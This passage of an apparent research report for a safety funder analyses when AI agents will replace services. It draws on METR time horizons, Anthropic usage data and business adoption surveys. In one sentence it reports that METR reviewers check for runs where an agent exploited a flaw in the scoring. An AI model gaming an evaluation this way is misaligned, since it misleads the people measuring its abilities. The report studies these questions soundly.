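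The foundation therefore has to make its own estimate. The forecasts support a substantial chance that agents will pass the capability test by 2030 if nobody deliberately slows development, but they provide much less evidence about delegation or dependence.

### What could delay delegation?

Reliability is probably the largest current obstacle. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will succeed half the time at some programming jobs that would take a person years or even decades, provided the jobs are easy to check and need few new ideas. If the AI has to succeed 90 percent of the time, the predicted length falls to hours or days. A software firm can tolerate many failures if automatic tests catch them, because it can discard bad attempts and try again. A law firm that files a bad contract may not discover the mistake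 for years. Errors also compound over a long job. If each of ten steps succeeds 90 percent of the time, all ten will succeed only about 35 percent of the time.

Cost matters too, because a firm has to pay for checking as well as computing. In Sytsma's model, the number of agents that a unit of hardware can run affected the results more than any other factor. Electricity could also become scarce, a limit the model does not explicitly include. Sytsma cites an estimate that AI data centres may need 327 gigawatts by 2030, nearly four times the 2022 level.

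The remaining obstacles are more institutional. Firms may hold back while it is unclear who is liable for an agent's mistakes. Regulators can require human approval, as the law already does in parts of medicine. Regulators may also have good reason to go slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman, economists cited by Sytsma, found that gradual adoption of a risky technology can be best because it lets people learn about the dangers. Customers may also refuse to use agents. In a survey by Wheeler and colleagues, Americans wanted AI to do much less in mental health than in travel.

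Poor reliability and high cost will probably be the first obstacles to fade, since AI companies make money by improving both. Liability, regulation and distrust are harder to predict. Insurers and courts could settle liability within a few years, or a single serious accident could make all three obstacles worse. These obstacles mainly lengthen the time between the capability test and delegation, and do little to postpone the test itself. The added time gives safety researchers a chance to study capable agents before most of the economy uses them.

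### Gradual change or sudden collapse?

The shift to agents is more likely to happen gradually, sector by sector, than through a sudden collapse of the services world. The obstacles differ greatly between programming, where a computer can check much of the work, and medicine, where a mistake can kill a patient. Companies also grant permissions one system at a time. In a discussion under *Tools want to become agents*, an older essay on the same question, one reader asked how anyone would stop people from making a tool more like an agent when each small step seemed like a good idea. Sytsma also expects a gradual move towards Agent World, despite having modelled the two extremes.

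The change could plausibly come faster, because many services now run on the same few general models. One better model could make agents more capable in dozens of industries on the same day. If AI takes over AI research as early as Lifland and colleagues predict, several such improvements could arrive within a year. Agents could well pass the capability test suddenly then, and AI companies might hand their research over to AI very quickly. Hospitals, courts and banks would still have to change their rules, contracts and staff, unless events moved so fast that those institutions no longer controlled the pace.

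A gradual change may have no visible turning point. As an invented example, suppose that of every 100 hours of AI work, 40 are in programming, 35 in office administration and 25 in medicine, law and everything else. Agents first take over all 40 hours of programming, which transforms that industry, but the world does not yet meet the delegation test. It meets the test once agents have also taken over a little more than 10 hours of administration, and nobody would notice the day this happened. The foundation would do better to estimate a separate date for each sector, since a grant for supervising programming agents might already be late when a similar grant for medical agents is still early.

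## What does the length of tasks given to AI reveal?

A foundation that estimates a separate date for each sector's shift to agents needs an indicator to track in each one. The most popular is the length of the tasks that AI handles. People tend to approve a smaller share of the steps in longer tasks, so tasks should get longer as a sector shifts to agents. But people often conflate three different lengths.

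### Three lengths for one task

Suppose a small shop wants to move its order records to a new database, a job that would take a freelance programmer six hours. The owner gives the job to an agent, which works for ten minutes, stops to ask which of two customer lists is current, and finishes after another 15 minutes of work.

The delegated task length is six hours, because that is how much human work the owner handed over. The run times are ten minutes and 15 minutes, because run time counts minutes on the clock until the system stops or a person steps in. The time horizon describes the model and has nothing to do with this particular job. If the model's time horizon is three hours, it completes three-hour tasks about half the time in tests, so the owner has given it something harder than that. (The numbers are invented.)

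A faster computer would shorten the run times without changing the other two lengths. A bolder owner would delegate longer tasks even if the model stayed the same. A better model would have a longer time horizon even if nobody used it.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The tasks used to measure it come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has full instructions and clear success criteria that a computer can check.

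METR measures how long each task is by paying skilled people to do it as quickly as they can. These people have about five years' relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that tracks the results. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another four, the task counts as two hours long. For some tasks, METR has no reliable timings and relies on experts' estimates.

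METR then runs the AI agent on every task several times. The current procedure uses six runs, while Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* gives about eight for the earlier tests. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring. Finally, METR fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, which predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. It can be written as:

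P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

P is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50 percent time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and k is 1, the model succeeds at 80 percent of 30-minute tasks, 50 percent of two-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks. Its 80 percent time horizon is 30 minutes, a quarter of its 50 percent time horizon.

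On the same curve, the 99 percent time horizon would be only 73 seconds. METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon for real models, because measuring it would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. This is unfortunate, because an owner who plans to leave an agent unsupervised cares more about the 99 percent horizon than the 50 percent one.

A model with a 50 percent success rate on tasks of a given length can still consistently succeed at some of them and consistently fail at others. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

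METR times people who have no previous knowledge of the job. A two-hour task is therefore one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who already knew the software might finish much sooner. The task must also be a single piece of work, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

### How fast the time horizon has grown

| Model | Released or tested | 50 percent time horizon |
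|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first four figures come from the January results, METR (2026), which used a larger set of tasks than before. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent. The choice of tasks also affects the figures. On the older set, GPT-5's time horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes.

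Estimates of the growth rate differ mainly because they cover different periods. The original paper found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. The January edition put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Many people now quote a figure of four months, which is between those two estimates.

These rates lead to very different plans. Task length must double 3.3 times to grow from 16 hours to 160, about a month of full-time work. That would take 23 months at the slowest rate, 13 months with a doubling every four months, and less than ten months at the fastest rate. An 18-month research project would finish in time only at the slowest rate.

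The growth rate is nevertheless more reliable than the time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human timings. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent, but a consistent error in the timings could shift every time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For example, if METR's testers all took twice as long as they should have, every time horizon would be double what it should be, but the growth rate would be the same. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the time horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The analysis deserves some caution because it is a pseudonymous blog post with code written mostly by AI. It also leaves open the possibility that METR used stronger testers for the harder tasks, which could make the growth rate wrong as well.

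A doubling in the length of tasks AI can complete may not always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models have already passed the easier range, so each doubling since 2025 probably reflects more improvement than the doublings just before it.

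METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the set of tasks it was using in May 2026. To find the task length at which a model succeeds 50 percent of the time, METR needs tasks the model usually completes and plenty that it usually fails. The original tasks ranged from one second to 16 hours. Once a model completes many of the longest ones, the 50 percent point lies beyond them, and METR can only guess its location by extending the curve.

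Even inside the range, a few tasks can decide the result. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical essay, counted only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for the leading models of its time, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's time horizon significantly. Most of those tasks were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning engineering, which AI companies deliberately train their models to do. The essay expresses doubt that the results carry over to other work, though it does not claim that the companies train for the test.

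METR has since added harder tasks. Some would take people far longer than any in the old set, and others are more open-ended. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse at tasks that require judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

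The time horizon is therefore much better evidence about programming than about medicine or law. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a rougher version of the method to other activities, including self-driving and operating a computer. METR found similar exponential growth from very different starting points, and expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. For a sector with no tests of its own, a foundation could assume a similar growth rate but should not assume the same number of hours.

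### How long are the tasks that people delegate?

Anthropic's Economic Index, a regular study of how people use its Claude models, has estimated the length of real tasks. For the January 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from its chat product, Claude.ai, and a million exchanges through the programming interface that businesses use to build Claude into their software. Claude then estimated how long each task would have taken a person and judged whether the task had succeeded. Anthropic grouped the tasks by type and fitted a straight line to the success rates.

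Claude's success rate fell to 50 percent on tasks that would take a person about 3.5 hours on the programming interface and about 19 hours in chat. Most of the sample came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has a time horizon of two hours in METR's tests. Anthropic suggests that the gap arises because people in a chat can break a long job into small steps and correct Claude after each one, and because they tend to bring tasks they expect Claude to complete.

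The figure is highest in chat, where a person is most involved, so the 19 hours should not be read as a sign of independence. A person who guides an AI through 19 hours' worth of work in small steps is using it much as Drexler imagined people using services. The number itself is also somewhat uncertain. In chat, Claude judged that it had completed 66 percent of the tasks that require a college degree and 70 percent of those that require less than a high school education. When success declines this gently, the line reaches 50 percent only at long task lengths, where a small change in slope could move the estimate by hours.

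A later edition shows that people can delegate much more without any change in the task. Anthropic found that someone writing a blog post in chat or in Cowork, its agent for office tasks, typically goes back and forth with Claude 13 times, while the typical Claude Code session that produces a blog post contains one human instruction. Across all kinds of output, Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher for autonomy on a five-point scale, and about two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more when doing the same tasks. The gap was still 0.26 points when Anthropic compared only sessions that used its Sonnet models. If a company moves its staff from chat to Claude Code, its work could become considerably more agentic in a week without any change in measured time horizons.

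OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), released in November, comes closer to measuring a time horizon for real work. It examines the tasks that OpenAI's own researchers give to coding agents. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents working without help completed 23 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in March and 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Results also varied by type of work, with agents succeeding 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of the time at writing software to run finished models.

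For a rough comparison with METR, we can apply the earlier curve, with k set to 1, to the middle of each range. This puts the 50 percent point at a little under an hour in March and roughly three hours in October. It doubles about every four months, which is close to METR's growth rate, but the level is far lower. Because the curve's slope comes from an invented example, only the general size of these estimates is meaningful.

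The writer Ramez Naam draws a more sceptical conclusion from the same sort of data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He calculates that AI succeeds 80 percent of the time at real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for unclear requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI one. He also finds that the task length for OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's work would predict.

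Part of this gap comes from whose working speed is used to measure the tasks. Naam notes that an expert in a field may work up to ten times as fast as the general programmers METR had in mind. Even a full tenfold adjustment would leave benchmarks ahead by a factor of three or four. Another part may exist because Naam compares the companies' figures with an extrapolation from a general index of AI ability rather than with new test results. The rest probably comes from the messiness of real work. METR's original paper found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

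The 50 percent point could rise quickly while the 80 percent point barely moves. Agents would then finish more of the long jobs while still failing at a persistent minority of short ones. Such agents are useful to a researcher who checks everything but unsuitable for a hospital that wants to stop checking.

The choice of tasks also affects these figures, and can raise or lower them. Anthropic's users made Claude look better by bringing tasks they thought it could handle. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they delegate as the models improved. If they moved on to harder jobs, the success rates understate the progress.

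### How long do agents run before someone steps in?

The main public evidence on run time is Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code. The median run lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one run in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January, then fell to about 42 minutes.

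Anthropic suggests two reasons for the slip. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from holidays may have switched from hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

Some of the rise in automatic approval among experienced users may come from people discovering the setting rather than from trust, because the program asks for approval of every action by default. Claude also limits its own run time by stopping to ask questions, most often to offer a choice between approaches. It did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it stopped more often than people interrupted it. A more careful model could therefore have shorter runs than a reckless one.

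Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. One piece of evidence is that the longest runs grew smoothly, when they should have jumped with each better model if the models' abilities alone had set the limit. Anthropic also found that Claude Code's success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

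Anthropic compares the 42 minutes with METR's earlier finding that about half the time, Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take people nearly five hours. As Anthropic points out, the 42 minutes is clock time rather than human working time. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. If an agent works five times as fast as a person, a 42-minute run does 3.5 hours of human work, which closes most of the gap for the longest runs. At that speed, the typical run still does less than four minutes of human work, although many people may only have small jobs to do.

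The evidence from Anthropic's staff is stronger because it covers results as well as time. But Anthropic released better models during those months, so its staff may have intervened less because Claude Code needed less help. The study supports the claim that many users could safely let Claude Code do more programming without interruption, but it gives little reason to trust an agent with a hospital's records, where mistakes are harder to spot and undo.

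### Reading a rise in the figures

A longer time horizon is evidence about the capability test of the shift. Growth in the length of delegated tasks is evidence about the delegation test, but only if people hand over whole jobs rather than guide the AI through them. Longer run times suggest that people step in less often, which is close to the definition of an agentic world, but run time is the easiest of the three measures to misread.

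Speed is one reason. Anthropic sells a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 that produces output 2.5 times as quickly. In the best case, it would cut the shop's 25 minutes of agent work to ten. On a chart of run times, it would look as if the shop relied less on agents, even though the owner had delegated the same job. Splitting work among several agents at once has a similar effect.

New users can also hide a trend. Suppose that 1,000 experienced users have an average run of 10 minutes. A few months later their average is 12 minutes, but 1,000 beginners have joined, and their average is 1 minute. The overall average falls to 6.5 minutes, though nobody has started to delegate less. Anthropic could remove this distortion by following the same people over time.

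Adding up the time of many agents, by contrast, makes it look as if each agent works alone for longer than it does. The work done by OpenAI's agents rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Fitting almost 46 hours of work into one day is possible only because researchers run several agents at the same time. By mid-October, more than two thirds of the researchers ran at least four at once. The total shows a large increase in use, but not that any single agent worked alone for longer.

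For safety, the longest runs may matter more than the typical one, because they give an agent the most opportunity to do damage. A product with a million runs a day would have a thousand above the 99.9th percentile in length. The people who start those runs are also likely to be early adopters, whose habits others may copy.

The longest runs, however, are a poor guide to whether agents do most of the work. If 999 runs last 45 seconds and one lasts 45 minutes, the long run takes up only about 6 percent of the total time. Some very long runs may also be failures. When people interrupted Claude Code, 17 percent of the time it was because it was slow, stuck or doing too much.

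Counting actions avoids some of these problems, because a faster model still has to take the steps. In the study of about 400,000 coding sessions, Anthropic found that each human instruction led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. The average was about 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions and about eight when the user kept control of the details. A typical instruction led to 12 actions when it came from an expert and five when it came from a novice, so a rise in the average could mean either that people trust the program more or that they have become better at using it.

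That study covers only sessions in which a person and Claude take turns. It excludes non-interactive use, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity. The excluded use probably includes much of the work that most resembles a future of AI agents. Anthropic also cannot reliably group separate API requests into sessions, so it does not know how long its customers' agents run.

Other companies have published even less comparable data. OpenAI's figures describe its own researchers, who are not typical customers, and Google has released similar figures for only one period. Naam criticises Anthropic for publishing less about its internal work than OpenAI does. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* is a rare outside attempt, combining run times with records of programmers' output, but it uses private data and also studies Claude Code.

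No data comparable to Anthropic's logs covers agents in hospitals, law firms or government offices. The foundation could fill some of this gap fairly cheaply by asking the same few hundred organisations every three months how many hours a person would need to do the typical task they give an agent, and how often anyone checks the result. The survey would be slower and less precise than the logs, but it would cover sectors where the foundation may still have time to act.

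## What do agent adoption figures reveal?

Several organisations already survey businesses about AI, so the foundation can look at their results before paying for a survey of its own. In 2026 they reported that about 18 percent of American firms used AI, that 40 percent of large companies were scaling up agents, and that 15 percent of organisations had agents at scale. These figures measure different degrees of adoption in different groups of firms, so they don't necessarily conflict.

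A hospital might buy licences for an AI product, which gives its staff access, and then have one department try an agent that drafts replies to patients. It uses agents at scale once they draft most replies in many departments. Letting them send replies without a person's approval is a stronger commitment, and the delegation test of the shift requires it. The hospital depends on agents once it has too few clerks to take the work back, which is what the dependence test requires. Most surveys cover only the stages before these last two.

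### Access and trial

In late 2025, about six in ten workers had AI tools approved by their employers, up from fewer than four in ten a year earlier, according to Help Net Security's *More employees get AI tools, fewer rely on them at work*. A smaller share used the tools in their everyday work, and only a quarter of organisations had moved a significant share of their AI experiments into production. The figures come from a survey of 3,235 senior leaders by the consulting firm Deloitte. Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* describes the organisations it sampled as "on the leading edge of AI", so ordinary firms were probably further behind.

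The best evidence on ordinary firms comes from a nationally representative business survey that the American government runs every two weeks. In surveys from December 2025 to May 2026, between 17 and 20 percent of firms reported using AI in the previous two weeks, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The rate was 37 percent among firms with at least 250 employees, about 40 percent in the information sector, and 14 percent in retail. Use grew among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size* charts the same data to August and shows a similar pattern, with roughly a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest using AI.

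These numbers are weak evidence about agents, because a firm counts as an AI user if its manager drafts emails with a chatbot. The long-term trend can also be misleading. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", but it now asks about AI used "in any business function". The broader question probably raised the figure even where firms had not changed how they used AI.

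Firms have predicted their own use of AI fairly well. At the start of 2025, around 9 percent planned to use it within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) reports that adoption at the end of June matched those plans. Just over 20 percent expected to use it in the first half of 2026, and 19.8 percent were doing so by early May.

### Use at scale

The best-known figures on agents come from another consulting firm, McKinsey, which surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow by themselves. Forty percent of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue said their organisation was scaling agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed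 at 22 percent.

An organisation counted toward the 40 percent even if it was scaling agents in only one business function. The most common function was IT, where 12 percent of all respondents reported scaling them. Only about two in ten said their organisation was scaling agents across the whole enterprise, compared with 47 percent for chatbots. One in five said operating costs had limited their use of AI.

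In a separate study from the one on access, Deloitte surveyed 501 leaders at American organisations between April and June 2026. It found that 42 percent were still testing agents or had only a few in use, 43 percent were expanding them across functions, and 15 percent had reached scaled adoption. Scaled adoption required many agents working in coordination, a much stricter standard than McKinsey's.

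Deloitte also surveyed only organisations that were already at least piloting agents. If, for illustration, half of all comparable organisations had no agents, the share at scale would be 7.5 percent rather than 15. Every respondent was directly involved in their organisation's agent strategy or implementation, and might judge its progress generously.

| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Result |
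|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Census Bureau | A representative sample of American firms | Any use of AI in the past two weeks | 17 to 20 percent |
| McKinsey, reported by Tinkoff and colleagues | 1,719 people in 97 countries | Scaling agents in at least one function | 40 percent at large organisations, 22 percent at smaller ones |
| Deloitte | 501 leaders at organisations already piloting or using agents | Many coordinated agents at scale | 15 percent |

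The figures differ most for AI in general. Nearly nine in ten of McKinsey's respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function, more than four times the Census rate. Much of this gap comes from firm size. The Census Bureau counts a corner shop and a national bank as one firm each, while 36 percent of McKinsey's respondents worked for organisations with revenues above $1 billion. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, puts adoption at 18 percent of firms, but at 32 percent when it weights firms by number of employees. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, the rate was 50 to 60 percent.

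Employees can also use AI when their employer has not formally adopted it. The working paper found that workers used AI for their tasks in 23 percent of firms, while 18 percent of firms used it in a business function. A manager might count this informal use in one survey but not in another. Finally, people interested in AI are probably more willing to answer McKinsey's questions about it.

The Census figures are therefore the better guide to how common AI is, and McKinsey's are more useful for the direction of change at large companies. McKinsey had 595 respondents from large organisations in 2026. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, much smaller than the 13-point rise. McKinsey's sample was not random, but if it leaned towards enthusiasts in both years, the rise should be more reliable than either year's level.

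### Action without approval

In July 2025, Harvard Business Review Analytic Services surveyed 603 business and technology leaders. Fortune (2025) reports that 43 percent trusted agents only with limited or routine operational tasks, and 39 percent restricted them to supervised uses or work outside the core of the business. Amazon Web Services and Workato, which sells automation software, sponsored the survey. Both would have gained from results showing more trust in agents, so the limited trust reported here is easier to believe.

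Teams that had put agents into production were cautious as well. *Enterprise agents struggle to reach production or find adoption* (2025), a blog post, describes a survey, led by the researcher Melissa Pan, of more than 300 such teams. Their agents had some freedom to choose their steps, but the survey found that 68 percent ran for fewer than ten steps before they needed a person. Developers struggled to check whether agents were working correctly, so they kept the designs simple.

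*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports surveys that VentureBeat, a technology news site, ran among its readers and panel members. Production changes are changes to software that customers or staff already use. In July, 75 percent of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents either let some of these changes go live after automated tests alone or were building systems to allow this within a year. In August, the share was 56 percent. Over the same month, the share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20 to 42 percent.

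The 56 percent consists of 32 percent who already allowed such changes and 24 percent who were working towards allowing them. Even the 32 percent allowed them only for specific agents or changes they considered low-risk. The headline figure therefore overstates how many organisations had given up human approval, both before and after the fall.

The August sample was also small. Of VentureBeat's 140 respondents, 16 percent worked at organisations with no autonomous agents, which leaves about 118. In a random sample of that size, the 56 percent would have a margin of error of about 9 points. If July's sample was about as large, chance alone would rarely produce a fall of 19 points. But the respondents chose to take part, and the two months' samples contained different people, so the fall may partly reflect differences in who answered.

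Plumb checks one such difference. People with the final say over AI purchases made up 44 percent of respondents in July and 53 percent in August. In July, 88 percent of this group were permissive, which was above average, so having more of them should have raised the August figure slightly. But the permissive share of the group fell to 61 percent in August. Differences in industry or company size could still have contributed.

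July may also have been an unusual month. *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap* reports 66 percent for an earlier wave, which would make the fall to August only ten points. But that wave may have counted organisations without agents, in which case the comparable August figure is 47 percent and the fall is again 19 points. VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* reports that the share of organisations fully trusting automated tests nearly tripled between June and July. Companies seldom change their minds that fast, and such a swing is more typical of surveys that sample a small, different group each time.

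If the fall is real, bad experiences may have contributed to it. In the earlier wave, according to Machine Learning Times, half of the organisations had released an agent that passed their tests and then failed a customer. In August, 61 percent of the organisations that tested before release reported at least one such failure in the past year, involving an agent or another feature built on a language model. But Plumb notes that the data cannot establish a cause. The call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development cannot have caused the fall, because he published it in September, after the survey.

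The results are too weak to show that businesses in general have turned against autonomous agents, but they support the more modest conclusion that companies can withdraw permission as well as grant it. When asked which spending on reliability would grow most, 30 percent of August's respondents chose human review and 21 percent chose automated testing. This suggests that safety research on how to review agents' work well would have customers even if firms keep people in charge.

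### Signs of dependence

An organisation that depends on agents should have fewer people who can do the work without them. Only 14 percent of McKinsey's respondents at organisations using AI reported that it had helped to shrink the workforce in the past year, whereas 32 percent had expected it to a year earlier. The proportion expecting cuts in the coming year has still risen to 39 percent. The Census working paper found workforce reductions linked to AI in only 2 percent of firms. It also found that 66 percent of users used AI only to help with tasks, not to take them over.

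Job cuts are an imperfect sign of dependence on AI, because a company can come to rely on it without dismissing anyone. The company might grow without hiring, or its staff might forget how the old process worked. McKinsey found that 32 percent of respondents' organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it with AI coding tools. Some of these organisations may later struggle to maintain this software without the same tools.

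Rebuilding a process around agents also makes it harder to return to the old process. Deloitte distinguishes this redesign from "layering", in which a company adds agents to a process that people already know how to run. A company that has only layered agents can usually remove them and run the process as before. Layering is still more common, partly because it pays back sooner. An AI architect at a healthcare company told Deloitte that redesign was currently too expensive to justify.

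In Deloitte's survey, 31 percent of respondents expect to have rebuilt at least half of their processes around agents within two years, and 74 percent expect to have done so within four. Only 16 percent described their processes as prepared for agents, and another 5 percent as highly prepared, so the four-year forecasts are probably optimistic. Still, they suggest that the dependence test could be met several years after agents become common in these organisations.

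### Automated and collaborative use

Managers may not know how their staff use AI, so usage records are useful for checking surveys. Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations into "automation", in which a person gives Claude a task and adds little further input, and "augmentation", in which the person and Claude work on a task together.

In August 2025, automation overtook augmentation on Claude.ai for the first time. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that by November augmentation had climbed to 52 percent and automation had fallen to 45 percent. The share of conversations in which people gave an instruction and simply took the result dropped from 39 to 32 percent. Anthropic suspected that new features, such as file creation and memory, had encouraged people to stay involved for longer. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) found that augmentation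 had risen slightly again in chat and automation had fallen sharply in the programming interface that businesses use.

These categories do not measure agency, so the figures do not show that the shift to agents has reversed. Anthropic's example of an automated request is "translate this document", and translation is Drexler's standard example of a service. Meanwhile, a person who repeatedly redirects an agent through a hundred-step programming job could count as collaborating with it. The automated share could therefore fall while agents take on more work. In the same February data, people in chat gave Claude slightly more autonomy than in November, even though augmentation had risen.

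The figures are also harder to interpret because programming has been moving out of chat and into the business interface, where Claude Code now accounts for a large share of the traffic. Claude Code splits a job into many smaller calls, which Anthropic labels as separate tasks, so a single long job can appear in the sample as dozens of fragments. This may account for some of the fall in automation. Anthropic has since changed how it collects the data, which makes the series hard to extend.

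Changes in particular kinds of work may be more useful to a safety funder than the overall shares. Two kinds of automated work at least doubled their share of the business traffic between November and February: sales outreach, such as researching potential customers and drafting emails to them, and monitoring financial markets and proposing trades. A mistake in the financial work could cost much more than a bad sales email.

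Whether experienced users delegate more depends on the product. People who had used Claude for at least six months were less likely than newer users to hand over a task with a single instruction, and more likely to refine the result. But in Claude Code, experienced users approve actions automatically more often. As the average user becomes more experienced, the automated share of chat use could therefore fall while agents get more freedom elsewhere.

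### Published agent configurations

Setting up an agent for a recurring job shows more commitment than asking a chatbot a question. *Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, KAIST, 2026) looked for evidence of this commitment in "skill" files, which contain instructions for an agent to do a particular job. The researchers started with 3.8 million skill files on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They kept 887,568 after removing duplicates and files that could not be retrieved, had very short descriptions, were not in English or were unrelated to work.

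They then compared the files with nearly 18,000 descriptions of tasks from a US government database of occupations. A language model turned each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the researchers measured how similar each task was to each file. An occupation's score is:

Score = Σ (w × s)

Here s is a task's average similarity to all the files, and w is the task's importance in the occupation, with the weights adding up to 1. The scores ranged from 0.041 for oral surgeons to 0.191 for computer programmers. We can use them to compare occupations, but they do not measure what share of the work anyone has delegated.

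Information-heavy occupations, such as management analysts and technical writers, scored highest, and manual ones, such as roofers, scored low. The ranking was almost unrelated to a well-known pre-2020 forecast of which jobs computers would take over. Lee and colleagues split the occupations into high and low groups under each measure. Of the occupations in at least one high group, only a third were in both, which is about what chance would produce if each group contained half of all occupations.

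Scores rose with wages among occupations that require a bachelor's degree or less, but fell with wages among those that require a master's degree or more. Doctors and other highly trained professionals may be unable to write down what they do, or may prefer not to. The data fit both explanations, which lead to different forecasts. Better models could quickly remove the first obstacle but would do less about the second.

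The scores also correlated more strongly with a measure of what AI can technically do (0.56) than with a measure of how people use Claude (0.26). Lee and colleagues suggest that people take the trouble to configure an agent only where the technology is reliable. But their index and the technical measure may agree partly because both depend on written descriptions of tasks.

The study has several biases as a measure of adoption. People who publish skill files are mostly technically skilled early adopters, and a hospital is unlikely to publish its own. A file also shows that someone wrote instructions for an agent, not that the agent ever ran or that it acted without approval. Because the study averages over all the files, an occupation could have plenty of agents built for it and still score low if its tasks don't resemble the typical file. For example, if 1,000 of the files matched a dermatologist's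 task almost perfectly, they would make up about 0.1 percent of the collection and raise the task's score by only about 0.001.

The results do hold up in other ways. Lee and colleagues found similar patterns in about 53,000 skills from a separate online marketplace, and a different language model produced a closely matching index. The study is reasonable evidence of which occupations early adopters are trying to automate first.

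### Consumers

Most of what is known about consumer use concerns chat rather than agents. Personal use rose from 35 to 42 percent of Claude.ai conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, as more casual users signed up. In Anthropic's later data from chat and Cowork, personal use made up about 35 percent of conversations on weekdays and nearly half at weekends. The most common results of personal conversations were explanations (25 percent) and recommendations (22 percent). A person who gets a recipe or an explanation and then decides what to do with it is using AI as a service.

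There are early signs that consumers are using agents for more ambitious projects. The Claude Code tasks that grow most at weekends include designing AI agents, quantitative trading and making games. Surveys of businesses are unlikely to include a hobbyist's trading agent, even though it may have access to a real brokerage account.

These users are a poor sample of the public. Among about 9,700 people whose survey answers Anthropic linked to their usage, around 30 percent worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4 percent of American workers, and only 12 percent were women. Researchers have also begun to study agents through usage records from Perplexity, an AI search company, and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Lee and colleagues point out that these studies do not link the work to standard occupational tasks, which makes it hard to compare agents with chatbots.

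### What a safety funder can infer

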